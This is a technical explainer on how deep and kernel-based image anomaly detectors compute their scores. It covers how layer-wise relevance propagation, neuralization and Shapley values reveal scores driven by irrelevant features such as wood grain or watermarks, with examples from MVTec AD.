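# Explaining deep anomaly detectors and finding scores driven by image artifacts

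## What an image anomaly detector computes and how its score can mislead

An image anomaly detector picks out unusual images, such as a photograph of a scratched part on a production line or a brain scan with a lesion. It learns from normal examples and gives each new image an anomaly score, a number that rises the more the image differs from them. The score alone doesn't show which features of the image raised it. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, give the example of a defective wooden panel with small holes in it. Their detector correctly gave the panel a high score, but when they calculated how much each pixel had contributed, the holes accounted for very little of the score. Most of it came from the stripes of the grain, which sound panels also have.

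The detector might pass a panel with the same holes but fainter grain, or reject a sound panel with bold grain, but an inspector who sees only the verdict on this panel would notice nothing wrong. Grain is part of the wood, but the irrelevant content is often an artifact, a property of the image that comes from how someone took, stored or processed it, such as a black border or noise from resizing. A score is artifact-driven if much of its value comes from artifacts or other irrelevant content. Such a score can still be high on exactly the images where it should be high.

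### Learning from normal images

Factories rarely have enough examples of defective parts to train a classifier to tell good parts from bad ones. Bergmann, Batzner and colleagues (2021), in *The MVTec Anomaly Detection Dataset*, point out that manufacturers tune their processes to produce as few defective parts as possible, which leaves plenty of pictures of good parts and hardly any of bad ones. Often nobody knows beforehand which defects will occur. In medicine, images of rare conditions are also scarce, and labelling takes up a specialist's time. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, note that producing anomalies on purpose is mostly not an option.

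Anything that isn't normal counts as an anomaly, so new defects may not resemble past ones, even if many past defects have been labelled. A classifier trained on scratches and dents may miss a part with the wrong colour. Practitioners therefore usually use one-class learning, which trains a detector only, or almost only, on normal examples. The training set sometimes includes a few labelled anomalies, and it can also contain unnoticed ones when people believe it is clean.

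Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as an observation from a region where normal data have low probability. This definition does not depend on why the observation is improbable. A photograph of a flawless part under a new lamp may therefore be as improbable as one of a cracked part under the old lamp. In the same review, Ruff and colleagues list changed lighting and recording devices from different manufacturers among the known sources of trouble.

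### Three ways to compute a score

A detector receives an image x as a list of numbers, 150,528 of them for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Most scores are essentially a squared distance ‖x − y‖², the sum of the squared differences between x and another list y. Detectors differ in what they use as y and in whether a neural network transforms the image first.

Some detectors compare x with the training images themselves. The kernel density estimator (KDE) judges how typical a point is by summing its similarity to all n training points, and its score is

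s(x) = −log [ (1/n) Σⱼ exp(−γ‖x − xⱼ‖²) ].

The exponential equals 1 when x is identical to the training image xⱼ and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows; γ sets how fast it falls. When γ is large, the score depends almost entirely on the closest training images, so it behaves like a softened distance to the nearest normal image. The one-class SVM is a similar kernel model that draws a boundary around the normal data using a weighted subset of the training points, called support vectors.

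Wood grain can dominate a score based on the squared distance between an image and its nearest normal neighbour. In an invented example, a grey image has 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all. A hole changes 100 of them by 1.0 each, and the grain, which never repeats exactly from one board to the next, changes all the others by 0.1. The hole adds 100 to the squared distance, while the grain adds 50,076 times 0.01, or about 501, which is five sixths of the total. In any plain sum over pixels, a faint difference across the whole image can outweigh a large difference in a small area.

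Reconstruction detectors subtract a redrawn version of the image. An autoencoder, the common choice, squeezes x through a narrow middle layer and expands it again into an image r(x). Training minimises the difference on normal images, and the score is the reconstruction error, also called the residual:

s(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖².

The narrow layer matters because a network that could copy its input exactly would reach zero error on every image, including those with defects. The designer hopes that a network trained only on normal images will reconstruct those well and defects poorly. But the network may reproduce a defect accurately, or it may reconstruct harmless fine detail poorly and so raise the score of a good part.

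A deep one-class model measures distance after a neural network φ has turned the image into a shorter list of features. Training pulls the features of normal images towards a fixed centre c, and the score is

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖².

A network can trivially satisfy this objective by mapping every image to c, so designers have to prevent that, for instance by freezing a network already trained on another task. The features needn't weight every pixel equally, which can help with the grain. Unequal weighting also makes the detector miss some defects, because a defect that φ discards adds nothing to the distance.

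PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, introduced, combines distance to training examples with network features. It cuts the problem into patches. A network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, turns each small region of each normal image into a feature vector, and these vectors go into a memory bank. The full bank is big: *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), whose version of PatchCore takes 784 patches from every image, puts it at some 200,000 vectors for a typical category of 200 to 300 training images. PatchCore therefore keeps only a subset, chosen so that no discarded vector lies far from a retained one. For a new image it finds the distance from each patch to the nearest entry mⱼ in the bank and takes the largest:

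s(x) = maxₖ minⱼ ‖φₖ(x) − mⱼ‖,

where φₖ(x) is the feature vector of patch k. Roth and colleagues then adjust this value according to how isolated the matching bank entry is, while *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* averages over the nine nearest entries instead of using one. The method has also travelled from factories to hospitals, with *Towards Continual Visual Anomaly Detection in the Medical Domain* (2025) applying it to medical images.

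When the image score is the maximum patch score, a thousand slightly odd patches of grain in the wood panel no longer add up. A single patch can determine the score, whether it contains a defect such as a hole or an artifact such as a border or a speck of noise.

### From a score to a decision

To turn scores into decisions, a user fixes a threshold τ and rejects every image with s(x) ≥ τ. When there are no defects to learn from, a common method is to choose a tolerable false alarm rate, say 5%, and set τ at the value that 5% of normal images exceed. The false negative rate is the share of truly anomalous images that fall below τ and pass. Lowering τ reduces misses but raises false alarms, so the right setting depends on how much harm each error does. Doctors screening for a disease may accept many false alarms, which further tests can clear up, so that they miss almost nobody. In a factory,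 missed parts continue down the production chain, waste work at later stages and can lead to a recall, as *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) observes. A threshold set under one set of conditions may also not suit another. If a new camera lowers every score a little, more defects pass, although neither the parts nor the detector have changed.

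Researchers who compare detectors usually want a measure that does not depend on one threshold. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the false alarm rate, over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC for whole images depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector that ranks every panel with a hole above every sound panel gets a 1, whether its scores are based on the holes or the grain.

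When the detector also marks a region, the Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted region and the annotated one, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. It is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two regions' sizes. A 300-pixel prediction that fully covers a 100-pixel defect scores 200/400, or 0.5. The F1 score is the same formula applied to whole images, with rejected images in place of predicted pixels.

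### The MVTec AD dataset

Much of the evidence on industrial detectors comes from one public dataset, MVTec AD, which the Munich software company MVTec released for non-commercial use. It has 15 categories, made up of five textures (carpet, grid, leather, tile and wood) and ten objects, including bottles, screws, pills and zippers. Bergmann and colleagues count 5,354 images. The 3,629 training images show no defects, and the test set contains 467 good images and 1,258 defective ones covering 73 types of defect. Each category has its own training set, so a detector for wood is trained only on images of wood.

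The test sets are small once divided by category. Wood has 247 training images, 19 good test images and 60 defective ones. Its AUROC is calculated from 1,140 pairs of a defective and a good image, but every pair uses one of the same 19 good images, and a single false alarm changes the false alarm rate by about five percentage points. Defective images also make up nearly three quarters of the whole test set, a proportion that no working factory would have.

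The dataset is valuable here because it includes pixel masks. Annotators outlined the defects in every defective image, marking 1,888 regions in total. The obvious use of a mask is to grade how well a detector locates a defect. Researchers can also lay the mask over a map of what drove the anomaly score and see whether the two agree. This check works best for holes, stains and scratches, which have a definite location. Ruff and colleagues raise the harder case of an image that is anomalous because something normal is missing, and they leave open what a correct explanation would highlight.

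### Dividing a score among the pixels

A heatmap is an image showing how much each pixel contributed to a score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces one by dividing the model's output among its inputs. In the description by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, the pixel shares R₁, R₂ and so on have to satisfy

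Σₚ Rₚ = f(x),

so that they add up to the output f(x). The division runs backwards through the network. Starting from the output, each unit passes its share down to the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what they supplied, until the whole amount has reached the pixels.

For a squared distance between two images, the last step is almost trivial because each pixel's share is its own squared difference. In the invented wood example, a heatmap would assign 100 to the hole and 501 to the grain. LRP needs layers, which a KDE lacks until neuralization rewrites it as an exactly equivalent neural network.

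LRP divides the anomaly score among the pixels, while the older method of sensitivity analysis measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. A pixel can have a large share of the score but little local effect, or the reverse. Ruff and colleagues acknowledge that one model may have several equivalent network forms, and that the LRP heatmap depends on which form the analyst picks. So a heatmap that lies mostly on the grain is a strong reason to suspect that the grain is driving the score, and a sensible next step is to change the grain and see whether the score changes.

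### The Clever Hans effect without labels

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small, unintended changes in its handler's expression and posture, according to *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*. In machine learning, the Clever Hans effect is a correct prediction made for an irrelevant reason. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe an image classifier that recognised horses largely by a source tag, which appeared in the lower left corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset. When they added the tag to a picture of a car, the classifier's prediction changed to "horse".

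The classifier learned to use the tag because it appeared with the label "horse", and training rewarded the model for relying on it. A one-class detector treats every training image as normal, so an artifact has no label to correlate with, and misplaced scores must have another cause. In 2020 Kauffmann and colleagues attributed them mainly to the structure of the detectors, specifically what they measure, and argued that even vast amounts of data don't fix the problem. A squared pixel distance, for example, counts every difference between pixels, including the grain. Four years later Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues extended the argument to a broader range of models that learn without labels. They attributed the problem more to inductive biases, the assumptions built into a model and its training procedure, than to the data.

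Ruff and colleagues explain the wood-panel result differently. In their example, the defect is a liquid stain, but the heatmap again highlights the grain. They attribute the KDE's high AUROC to a spurious correlation in the test set between the model's response to the grain's stripes and the presence of defects. The two accounts are compatible, since the KDE's structure explains why grain affects the score, and a coincidence in the test images would explain why that score still ranked defective panels highest. Agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be, because Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller co-wrote all three and also helped to develop LRP.

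Training data can make scores misleading even when it has no labels. If every normal scan in a hospital's collection comes from one machine, the detector learns to treat the look of that machine's images as part of being normal, and a healthy patient's scan from another machine may get a high score.

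## Explaining kernel density estimators and one-class SVMs by rewriting them as neural networks

Neuralization gives a KDE or a one-class SVM the layers that LRP needs. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon, 2018; journal version 2020) shows how to do this for the one-class SVM without retraining it.

They start from the quantity that a one-class SVM computes,

g(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ k(‖x − uⱼ‖).

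The uⱼ are the support vectors, and their positive weights αⱼ add up to 1. The kernel k turns a distance into a similarity, so g is large for an image that resembles the training data. A KDE has the same form, with every training image as a support vector and every weight equal to 1/n, so one derivation covers both.

### Matching any template or none

Suppose the normal images all show airplanes. A new image is normal if it matches any of the stored airplanes, so a network can recognise normal images by computing the similarity to each one and keeping the largest value. This operation is called max-pooling, and many image classifiers use it. An image is anomalous only if it matches none of the stored airplanes. To detect this, the network can compute the distance to each stored airplane and keep the smallest, which is called min-pooling. If the smallest distance is large, the image is anomalous.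 Kauffmann and colleagues point out that using max-pooling to detect anomalies would be impractical, because the network would need a template for every possible image without an airplane.

A network with a layer of distances and one with a layer of similarities can rank images identically. Their explanations differ because LRP divides a score according to the network's layers.

The output also has to be a number worth dividing. The SVM's g lies between zero and a fixed maximum and fades to zero far from the data, which suits a measure of how normal an image is. It suits a measure of anomaly badly, since two images far from the data both get a g close to zero even if one is twice as far away as the other. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore set two conditions for what they call a measure of outlierness, o(x). It must never be negative, and far from the data it must grow like a power of the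 distance:

o(tx) / ‖tx‖^q → c as t → ∞, for some q ≥ 1 and c > 0.

The distance to the mean of the data satisfies the definition. The negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian distribution with a covariance learned from the data fails the second condition, because it rises faster in directions in which the training images vary little. This condition can be a drawback, because an engineer might want a change in a pixel that never varies to count for more than the same change in a busy texture. The definition instead requires plain pixel distance, which let faint grain outweigh a hole in the earlier wood example.

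### Why the two questions get different answers

Kauffmann and colleagues explain why an image is normal in terms of the support vectors. Each support vector uⱼ contributes its term αⱼk(‖x − uⱼ‖) to the sum, so the explanation is a list of stored images that the new one resembles. They argue that it makes little sense to attribute these contributions further to pixels. If an image coincides with a support vector, the similarity is at its peak and falls off equally in every direction, so there is no reason to credit one pixel more than another.

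An anomaly, by contrast, is far from all the support vectors and at a similar distance from each, so it hardly matters which is closest. The informative part is how far the image lies from the data and in which direction, where a direction in the space of images is a pattern of pixels.

Four years later, in *Explaining the Predictions of Unsupervised Learning Models*, Montavon, Kauffmann and colleagues (2022) qualified the first half of this argument. They approximated the Gaussian kernel with thousands of cosine waves, each running in a random direction. Because each wave has a direction, unlike the kernel, it can divide its contribution unequally among the features. On records of 440 wholesale customers, they could show that one customer was typical in most spending categories but less so in frozen goods. Normality can therefore be explained by features, but the explanation applies to an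 approximation of the original model.

### The Gaussian kernel as two layers

For the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²), the measure of outlierness is the negative logarithm of g:

o(x) = −log Σⱼ αⱼ exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²).

Because αⱼ = exp(log αⱼ), each weight can move inside its exponential. That splits the formula into two layers:

hⱼ = γ‖x − uⱼ‖² − log αⱼ,

o = −log Σⱼ exp(−hⱼ).

The first layer computes an effective distance hⱼ to each support vector, which is the scaled squared distance plus a penalty if the support vector has a small weight. The second layer takes a soft minimum of these distances. The smallest hⱼ produces the largest exponential, so the output o is almost equal to the smallest hⱼ when it is much smaller than the others. All the steps up to this point are exact.

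The backward pass uses deep Taylor decomposition, which derives the LRP rule for each layer from a Taylor expansion. Such an expansion describes a function near a reference point by its slopes there. If the function is zero at the reference point, the slope for each input, times the distance that input has moved, gives that input's share of the output. For the soft minimum, Kauffmann and colleagues take as reference the point where every effective distance is lower by exactly o, which makes the output zero. The slope for hⱼ is then

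pⱼ = exp(−hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−hₖ),

the softmax of the negative distances. These numbers are positive and add up to 1, so support vector j receives Rⱼ = pⱼ · o(x), and together the support vectors receive the whole score. The nearest one gets the most.

Each support vector then divides its amount among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences from its own pixels, and pixel i collects

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ (xᵢ − uⱼᵢ)² / ‖x − uⱼ‖².

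A pixel therefore scores highly if it differs from the same pixel in the nearest normal images, whether something unexpected is present or something expected is missing. When Kauffmann and colleagues trained a one-class SVM on neutral online comments and applied it to a personal attack, words such as "the" and "to" received relevance because they were missing from the message. Ruff and colleagues left open what to highlight when an image is anomalous because something is missing, and this gives one answer for detectors of this kind.

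The same construction works for t-Student kernels, k = 1/(a + ‖x − uⱼ‖^q), where a is a positive constant. Here the measure of outlierness is m/g(x), with m the number of support vectors, and the effective distances are hⱼ = (a + ‖x − uⱼ‖^q)/αⱼ. The second layer becomes their harmonic mean,

o = m / Σⱼ (1/hⱼ),

which is also a soft minimum, but a gentler one. A support vector's share is proportional to 1/hⱼ instead of exp(−hⱼ), so distant training images keep a noticeable part of the score.

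### An example with two training points

Take two training points, (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the input (1, 3). The squared distances are 1 + 9 = 10 and 9 + 9 = 18. To keep the numbers simple, leave out the weights and divide by γ, so that the score has the units of a squared distance:

o = −(1/γ) log [exp(−10γ) + exp(−18γ)].

| | γ = 1 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 10.0 | 6.29 |
| Share of the point (0, 0) | 99.97% | 69% |
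| Share of the point (4, 0) | 0.03% | 31% |
| First feature | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| Second feature | 9.0 | 4.88 |

With γ = 1, the kernel is narrow and only the nearer point matters. The input differs from it by 1 in the first feature and 3 in the second, so the score splits 1 to 9 between them. With γ = 0.1, the kernel is wide enough for the second point to receive 31% of the score, and its share splits equally because the input differs from it by 3 in both features. The first feature's share of the total rises from 10% to 22%, although the input and the training data are the same. Practitioners usually choose γ to make the detector fit or perform well, but this choice also changes the heatmaps.

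The total falls from 10.0 to 6.29 because the weights are left out. With a weight of ½ for each point, the score for γ = 0.1 is 13.2, which lies between the smaller distance and the average of the two distances. The softmax shares stay the same.

### Tests with known and unknown causes

Kauffmann and colleagues first tested the method on a problem where they knew the cause of every anomaly. They joined pairs of 28 by 28 pixel images side by side. In the normal pairs, the left panel showed a handwritten MNIST digit of one class, such as zero, and the right panel was blank. Some anomalies had an extra digit in the right panel, so a correct heatmap should highlight only that panel. Others also had a digit of the wrong class on the left, so the heatmap should highlight both panels.

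They compared the one-class SVM with a Gaussian model that treats pixels as independent and divides each squared difference by the pixel's variance. Both gave good explanations when only the right panel was wrong, and both assigned a little relevance to normal pairs, which should have had none. When both panels were wrong, the SVM's heatmaps covered both, but the Gaussian model's largely ignored the left. The right panel is always blank in training, so its pixels have almost no variance and any ink there outweighs everything else. Because the comparison changes both the detector and the explanation, it is stronger evidence for the argument about outlierness than for the backward pass.

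For photographs, nobody knows the true cause of a score in advance, so the second test measured only how faithful the heatmap was to the model. The usual procedure, pixel-flipping, destroys pixels from the most to the least relevant and records how fast the score falls. But destroying a pixel in an anomaly detector's input can raise the score, because the damage is unusual. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore set one pixel's differences from all support vectors, xᵢ − uⱼᵢ, to zero at each step instead of changing the pixels themselves. Once all the differences are zero, the score is that of a perfectly normal image.

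They trained one-class SVMs on 30,000 patches of 7 by 7 pixels from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and added up the patch scores for each image. Deep Taylor decomposition made the score fall fastest for all the kernels they considered. Sensitivity analysis did worse because it missed the pixels that had made the score large. Simple edge detection and the squared difference from an average patch were not competitive. The squared difference from the nearest support vector came closest, and the two methods tended towards the same performance with exponential kernels, the family that includes the Gaussian. This fits the two-point example, in which the nearest point accounts for nearly all of the score once the kernel is narrow.

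The adapted test somewhat favours the method, because it deletes the same differences that the method squares to rank the pixels. The intermediate steps also match no real image, because one pixel can't equal the corresponding pixels of many different support vectors at once.

For larger pictures, the researchers trained an SVM on patches of each picture and then used it to examine that same picture. It found a circle, invisible to the eye, that they had added to a photograph of a grid. In another picture, it marked a small defect but also the lamps. The researchers had to smooth the pictures when resizing them because the method was sensitive to aliasing, the jagged patterns that careless resizing leaves.

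### One architecture for three kinds of detector

In their 2020 paper on the Clever Hans effect, Kauffmann and colleagues extended the approach to autoencoders and deep one-class models by fitting all three kinds of detector into one network design. The design has one layer each for extracting features, computing distances and pooling those distances, though some detectors leave out a layer.

| Detector | Features | Distance from | Pooling |
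|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | none, uses pixels | every training image | soft minimum |
| Autoencoder | none, uses pixels | its own reconstruction | none |
| Deep one-class model | neural network | a fixed centre | none |

The backward pass runs through whichever layers exist. A soft minimum hands out softmax shares as before, and a distance layer gives each of its inputs its own squared difference. In the deep model those inputs are features instead of pixels, so standard LRP carries the amounts down through the network. A unit k with relevance Rₖ passes to each unit j below it roughly the fraction

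aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ,

where aⱼ is the activation of unit j and wⱼₖ the strength of its connection to k. The whole explanation takes one pass through the model. Heatmaps from different detectors also become comparable, which is what allowed the 2020 paper to set them against the defect masks of MVTec AD and find that high scores often came from the wrong pixels.

For an autoencoder, the procedure yields nothing new, because the heatmap is just the map of squared reconstruction errors. The procedure also simplifies by treating the reconstruction r(x) as fixed in the backward pass, even though r(x) depends on the whole input. If a dark blot in the middle of an image causes the autoencoder to reconstruct the far edge badly, the heatmap will mark the edge, where the error is, but highlight little at the blot that caused it.

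Montavon and colleagues combined the designs by building a KDE on the features of a pretrained network. If normal images activate a feature and the new image doesn't, the difference increases the distance, but LRP can't assign that increase to pixels because an inactive unit has no pixel pattern. They left this part of the score out of the heatmap and described the result as a partial explanation. A defect that consists of something missing may therefore raise the score but barely show in the heatmap, which is the reverse of what happens when the KDE works directly on pixels.

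### What the backward pass holds constant

The amounts Rⱼ assigned to the support vectors add up exactly to the score, but redistributing them to pixels requires an approximation. Each Rⱼ depends on the input through the distance ‖x − uⱼ‖² and the softmax share pⱼ, which also involves every other support vector. Deep Taylor decomposition lets only the distance vary. It holds pⱼ constant, along with a small correction term for the gap between hⱼ and the soft minimum.

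This works well if one support vector dominates, since its share then stays close to 1 under small changes. It is also exact along any path that raises all the effective distances by the same amount. It fails where the shares change quickly. In the two-point example with γ = 1, the second training point's share of the score is 0.03% when the input is at (1, 3) and 50% when it is at (2, 3), the midpoint between the two training points. Sensitivity analysis does worse at that midpoint. It gives the first feature no relevance, even though the input is 2 away from both training points in that direction, because a small step left or right moves the input closer to one point and equally far from the other, which makes the slope for that feature zero.

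High-dimensional images can violate the dominance condition altogether. Distances between random points in many dimensions tend to become alike, and Kauffmann and colleagues showed in 2020 that a KDE with nearly equal distances computes approximately

‖x − x̄‖² + constant,

the squared distance from the average training image x̄. Every training image then has about the same share, and pixel i receives an amount roughly proportional to the average of (xᵢ − uⱼᵢ)² over the training set. That average equals (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)² plus the variance of the pixel among normal images. So a pixel exactly at its normal average still gets relevance if it usually varies a lot, as the pixels of wood grain do. Part of a heatmap that lights up the grain may therefore be an amount that any sound board would receive. Computing heatmaps for some normal images as well would show how much.

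The heatmap also does not always add up to the score. In the 2018 version, a support vector can pass on at most its own scaled squared distance. With weights of ½ and γ = 0.1, the example's score of 13.2 exceeds the nearer point's squared distance of 10, so the two features receive 2.74 and 8.26, and the remaining 2.22 is assigned to neither. Under Montavon and colleagues' 2022 rule, the support vectors pass on almost all of the score, and the features receive 2.96 and 10.26.

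### What the reference point decides

Every explanation of this kind measures the score relative to a reference point, and the choice of that point determines what the heatmap shows. Here each support vector has its own reference point, on the straight line between itself and the input. The heatmap therefore compares the image with its nearest normal neighbours, which may be quite different from the average normal image.

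One of the wholesale customers shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. This customer spent 3 monetary units a year on fresh products, against an average of about 12,000, and the KDE rated the customer as highly anomalous. Yet fresh products contributed less to the score than milk or frozen goods, where the customer's spending was less extreme. Montavon and colleagues traced this to the customer's group, probably small retailers with little refrigeration, whose members also bought few fresh products. In a comparison with the average customer, the low spending on fresh products would have contributed far more. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a reader who doesn't know which one a heatmap is based on can easily misread it.

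*Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) extends neuralization to ordinary SVMs and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which sort inputs into two labelled classes. The first layer of the resulting network compares the input with pairs of training points, one from each class, and two pooling layers combine the comparisons. A parameter η sets the reference point explicitly, moving it from the origin of the data at η = 0 to the midpoint of each pair at η = 1. Intermediate values gave the most accurate explanations, but the best value depended on the kernel, and narrower kernels needed a larger η. For an SVM with normalised data, Bley and colleagues recommend η = 0.4 log₁₀ γ + 0.4, limited to the range 0 to 1.

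The same paper offers the best evidence that the rewriting itself improves explanations. Bley and colleagues applied a simple explanation, the slope times the input, first to the original SVM and then to its network version. The rewriting alone improved the explanations on all 11 datasets, and the LRP rules improved them further. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations* (2019) had already reported that neuralization did better than a one-step approach without it for clustering models. Neither result is for anomaly detectors, and the 2025 paper shares Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon with the original work. *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025) applies specially developed explanation techniques to a wider range of unsupervised models.

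### Explaining the detector and explaining the defect

Even if none of these approximations mattered, the heatmap would still describe what the detector computed, which may have little to do with the defect. In the invented wood example, a heatmap that marked only the hole would look right to an inspector but would misrepresent how that detector reached its score.

People readily read more into a model's score than the model computes. In one of the personal attacks, the word that contributed most to the anomaly score was an ironic "Fantastic!". It contributed so much because "fantastic" is rare in neutral comments. Kauffmann and colleagues say the SVM did not detect the irony, since it only registers which words occur.

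A faithful heatmap shows what the detector relied on, so it should also change when the detector does. With the KDE on network features, the heatmap for an MVTec AD wood panel highlighted the scratch, whereas with the KDE on raw pixels it had emphasized the grain, although the panels and defects also differed. Someone still has to decide whether what the detector relied on is relevant.

Checking that a heatmap is faithful remains hard, and Montavon and colleagues list it among the open questions. The analyst has to pick a network form and choose among several propagation rules.

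### Shapley values as an alternative

Shapley values avoid the question of which network form to use, because they need only the model's outputs. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players according to what each adds to every possible team. Here the players are the d features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in the set S are present. Feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

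with the sum running over all sets S that don't contain i. Once v is fixed, this is the only division that satisfies four fairness conditions, among them that the shares add up to the total and that a feature which never changes anything gets nothing.

Defining v requires deciding what it means for a pixel to be absent. The common versions replace an absent pixel with values sampled from other data, but Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, point out that the choice of background samples can substantially affect the explanation. For an anomaly detector, combining pixels from two normal images may also produce an anomalous one. Mohammadi and colleagues avoid sampling because a Gaussian kernel is a product with one factor per feature, which lets them remove a feature by replacing its factor with 1. This is equivalent to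 setting the feature's difference from every training point to zero, as Kauffmann and colleagues did in their flipping test.

In the two-point example, this definition allows an exact check on LRP. Both training points have 0 as their second coordinate, so the second feature adds exactly 3² = 9 to the score, whatever the value of the first. With weights of ½ and γ = 0.1, the Shapley values are 4.22 for the first feature and 9 for the second, while LRP under the 2022 rule gave 2.96 and 10.26. Both methods attribute most of the score to the second feature, but LRP attributes 1.26 more to it. With γ = 1, this difference shrinks to about 0.6.

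Exact Shapley values take too much computation for most images. The formula requires the score for all 2ᵈ subsets of the d features, and direct calculation handled at most 20 features in 20 seconds. The algorithm of Mohammadi and colleagues scales to 1,000 features, and its running time grows with the square of the number of features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150 times as many features as that 1,000, so it would take about 23,000 times as much work. The algorithm also requires the model to be a weighted sum of kernels, so it applies to g, the measure of how normal an image is, but not to the anomaly score, which includes a logarithm.

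Sampling a few orders in which to remove the features takes less computation, and SHAP, the most popular family of Shapley methods, usually does something similar. Bley and colleagues compared it with LRP on their classifiers by removing features in the order of importance each method gave them and recording how soon the classification flipped. Their measure runs from −1 to 1, and lower is better. On BreastMNIST, a set of small medical images, LRP scored 0.04 and SHAP 0.35 for the SVM. On PneumoniaMNIST, LRP scored 0.19 and SHAP 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour classifier. SHAP scored better on some of the tabular datasets, such as car evaluations, which have few features to remove. LRP needed the equivalent of two evaluations of the model. SHAP used only 10 random removal orders per explanation, so more computation might narrow the gap on images.

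## Detectors with built-in anomaly maps compared with heatmaps computed afterwards

LRP and Shapley values start from a finished score and work back towards the pixels. Some detectors don't need this step, because they score each region of the image and then combine the scores into one number. The grid of regional scores is an anomaly map. An autoencoder's residual is one such map, with a score for every pixel, but most newer detectors score larger patches.

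### How FCDD produces its map

*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fully Convolutional Data Description (FCDD), a deep one-class model designed around its anomaly map. Deep one-class models often end in dense layers, where each output depends on the whole image and so has no location. FCDD has only convolutional and pooling layers, which slide small windows across their input. Each output therefore depends on a limited square of the image, called its receptive field, and the outputs are arranged in the same way as their squares.

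The network turns an image x into a small grid of numbers φₖ(x), one for each cell k. A pseudo-Huber loss makes each number positive:

aₖ(x) = √(φₖ(x)² + 1) − 1.

This is zero when the output is zero, grows like half the output's square for small outputs, and grows in proportion to the output for large ones. The anomaly score is the sum over all cells, s(x) = Σₖ aₖ(x).

Training uses the average cell, m(x) = s(x)/K, where K is the number of cells. The loss for one image is

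- m(x), if the image is normal;
- −log(1 − exp(−m(x))), if it is anomalous.

The first line pushes the maps of normal images towards zero. The second pushes the maps of anomalous images up, strongly when their values are near zero and hardly at all once they are large. Its loss is 4.6 when the cells average 0.01, 0.46 when they average 1, and below 0.01 when they average 5.

FCDD therefore needs some anomalous images, which can be random photographs from an unrelated collection (outlier exposure). For MVTec AD, Liznerski and colleagues instead added coloured blobs, which they call confetti noise, to pictures of good parts. The loss uses only the average of the map, so the network gets no information about where the blobs are. Bertoldo and Decencière (2022), in *[Reproducibility Report] Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, point out that this treats the whole picture as anomalous although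 most of it is unchanged. When a few real defects with masks are available, a second version of the loss raises the map's values only inside the mask.

The grid is coarser than the image, so FCDD enlarges it by placing a Gaussian bump at the centre of each cell's receptive field, scaling the bump by aₖ, and adding up all the bumps. It uses Gaussians because pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually influence the output most. The width σ of the bumps is a fixed choice that doesn't depend on the image. On MVTec AD, raising σ from 4 to 14 pixels improved the pixel AUROC (the probability that a defective pixel ranks above a sound one) from 0.857 to 0.922, although the anomaly scores don't depend on σ.

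A bright spot on the map may account for less than half of the score. Suppose a wood panel gives a grid of 784 cells, with an output of 3 in the four cells over a hole and 0.2 in the 780 cells over the grain. The hole contributes about 8.6 to the score and the grain about 15.4. The map would show a bright hole on a nearly dark panel, but 64% of the score would come from the grain. To find out what drove the score, an analyst has to add up the contributions from cells inside and outside the defect separately.

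FCDD's average pixel AUROC on MVTec AD was 0.92, against 0.89 for the best of the eight earlier methods in Liznerski and colleagues' comparison. It rose to 0.96 with one labelled example of each defect type (three to eight images per category). Bertoldo and Decencière reproduced the result for every category to within two percentage points. But they cautioned against the original paper's claim to a new state of the art, because one of the eight earlier methods had a better average rank across the categories and at least five methods outside the comparison reported more than 0.98. FCDD remains in use, for example in *Explainable Deep Anomaly Detection with Sequential Hypothesis Testing for Robotic Sewer Inspection* (2025).

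### The watermark experiment

Liznerski and colleagues also used FCDD's maps to look for a Clever Hans effect on photographs from PASCAL VOC. Lapuschkin and colleagues had earlier studied a classifier that recognised horses in this collection by a source tag, a watermark in the corner of some pictures. Liznerski and colleagues treated horses as anomalous and ImageNet pictures as normal, so a sound detector should have highlighted the horses.

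In several pictures, the watermark had high values and everything else had low ones. In others, the map highlighted bars, grids and fences, because many of the photographs show horses jumping over bars or standing in enclosures. The horse itself did not get the highest values in either group. Liznerski and colleagues explain that these features separated the classes well in training, and the model had no information that they would be undesirable later.

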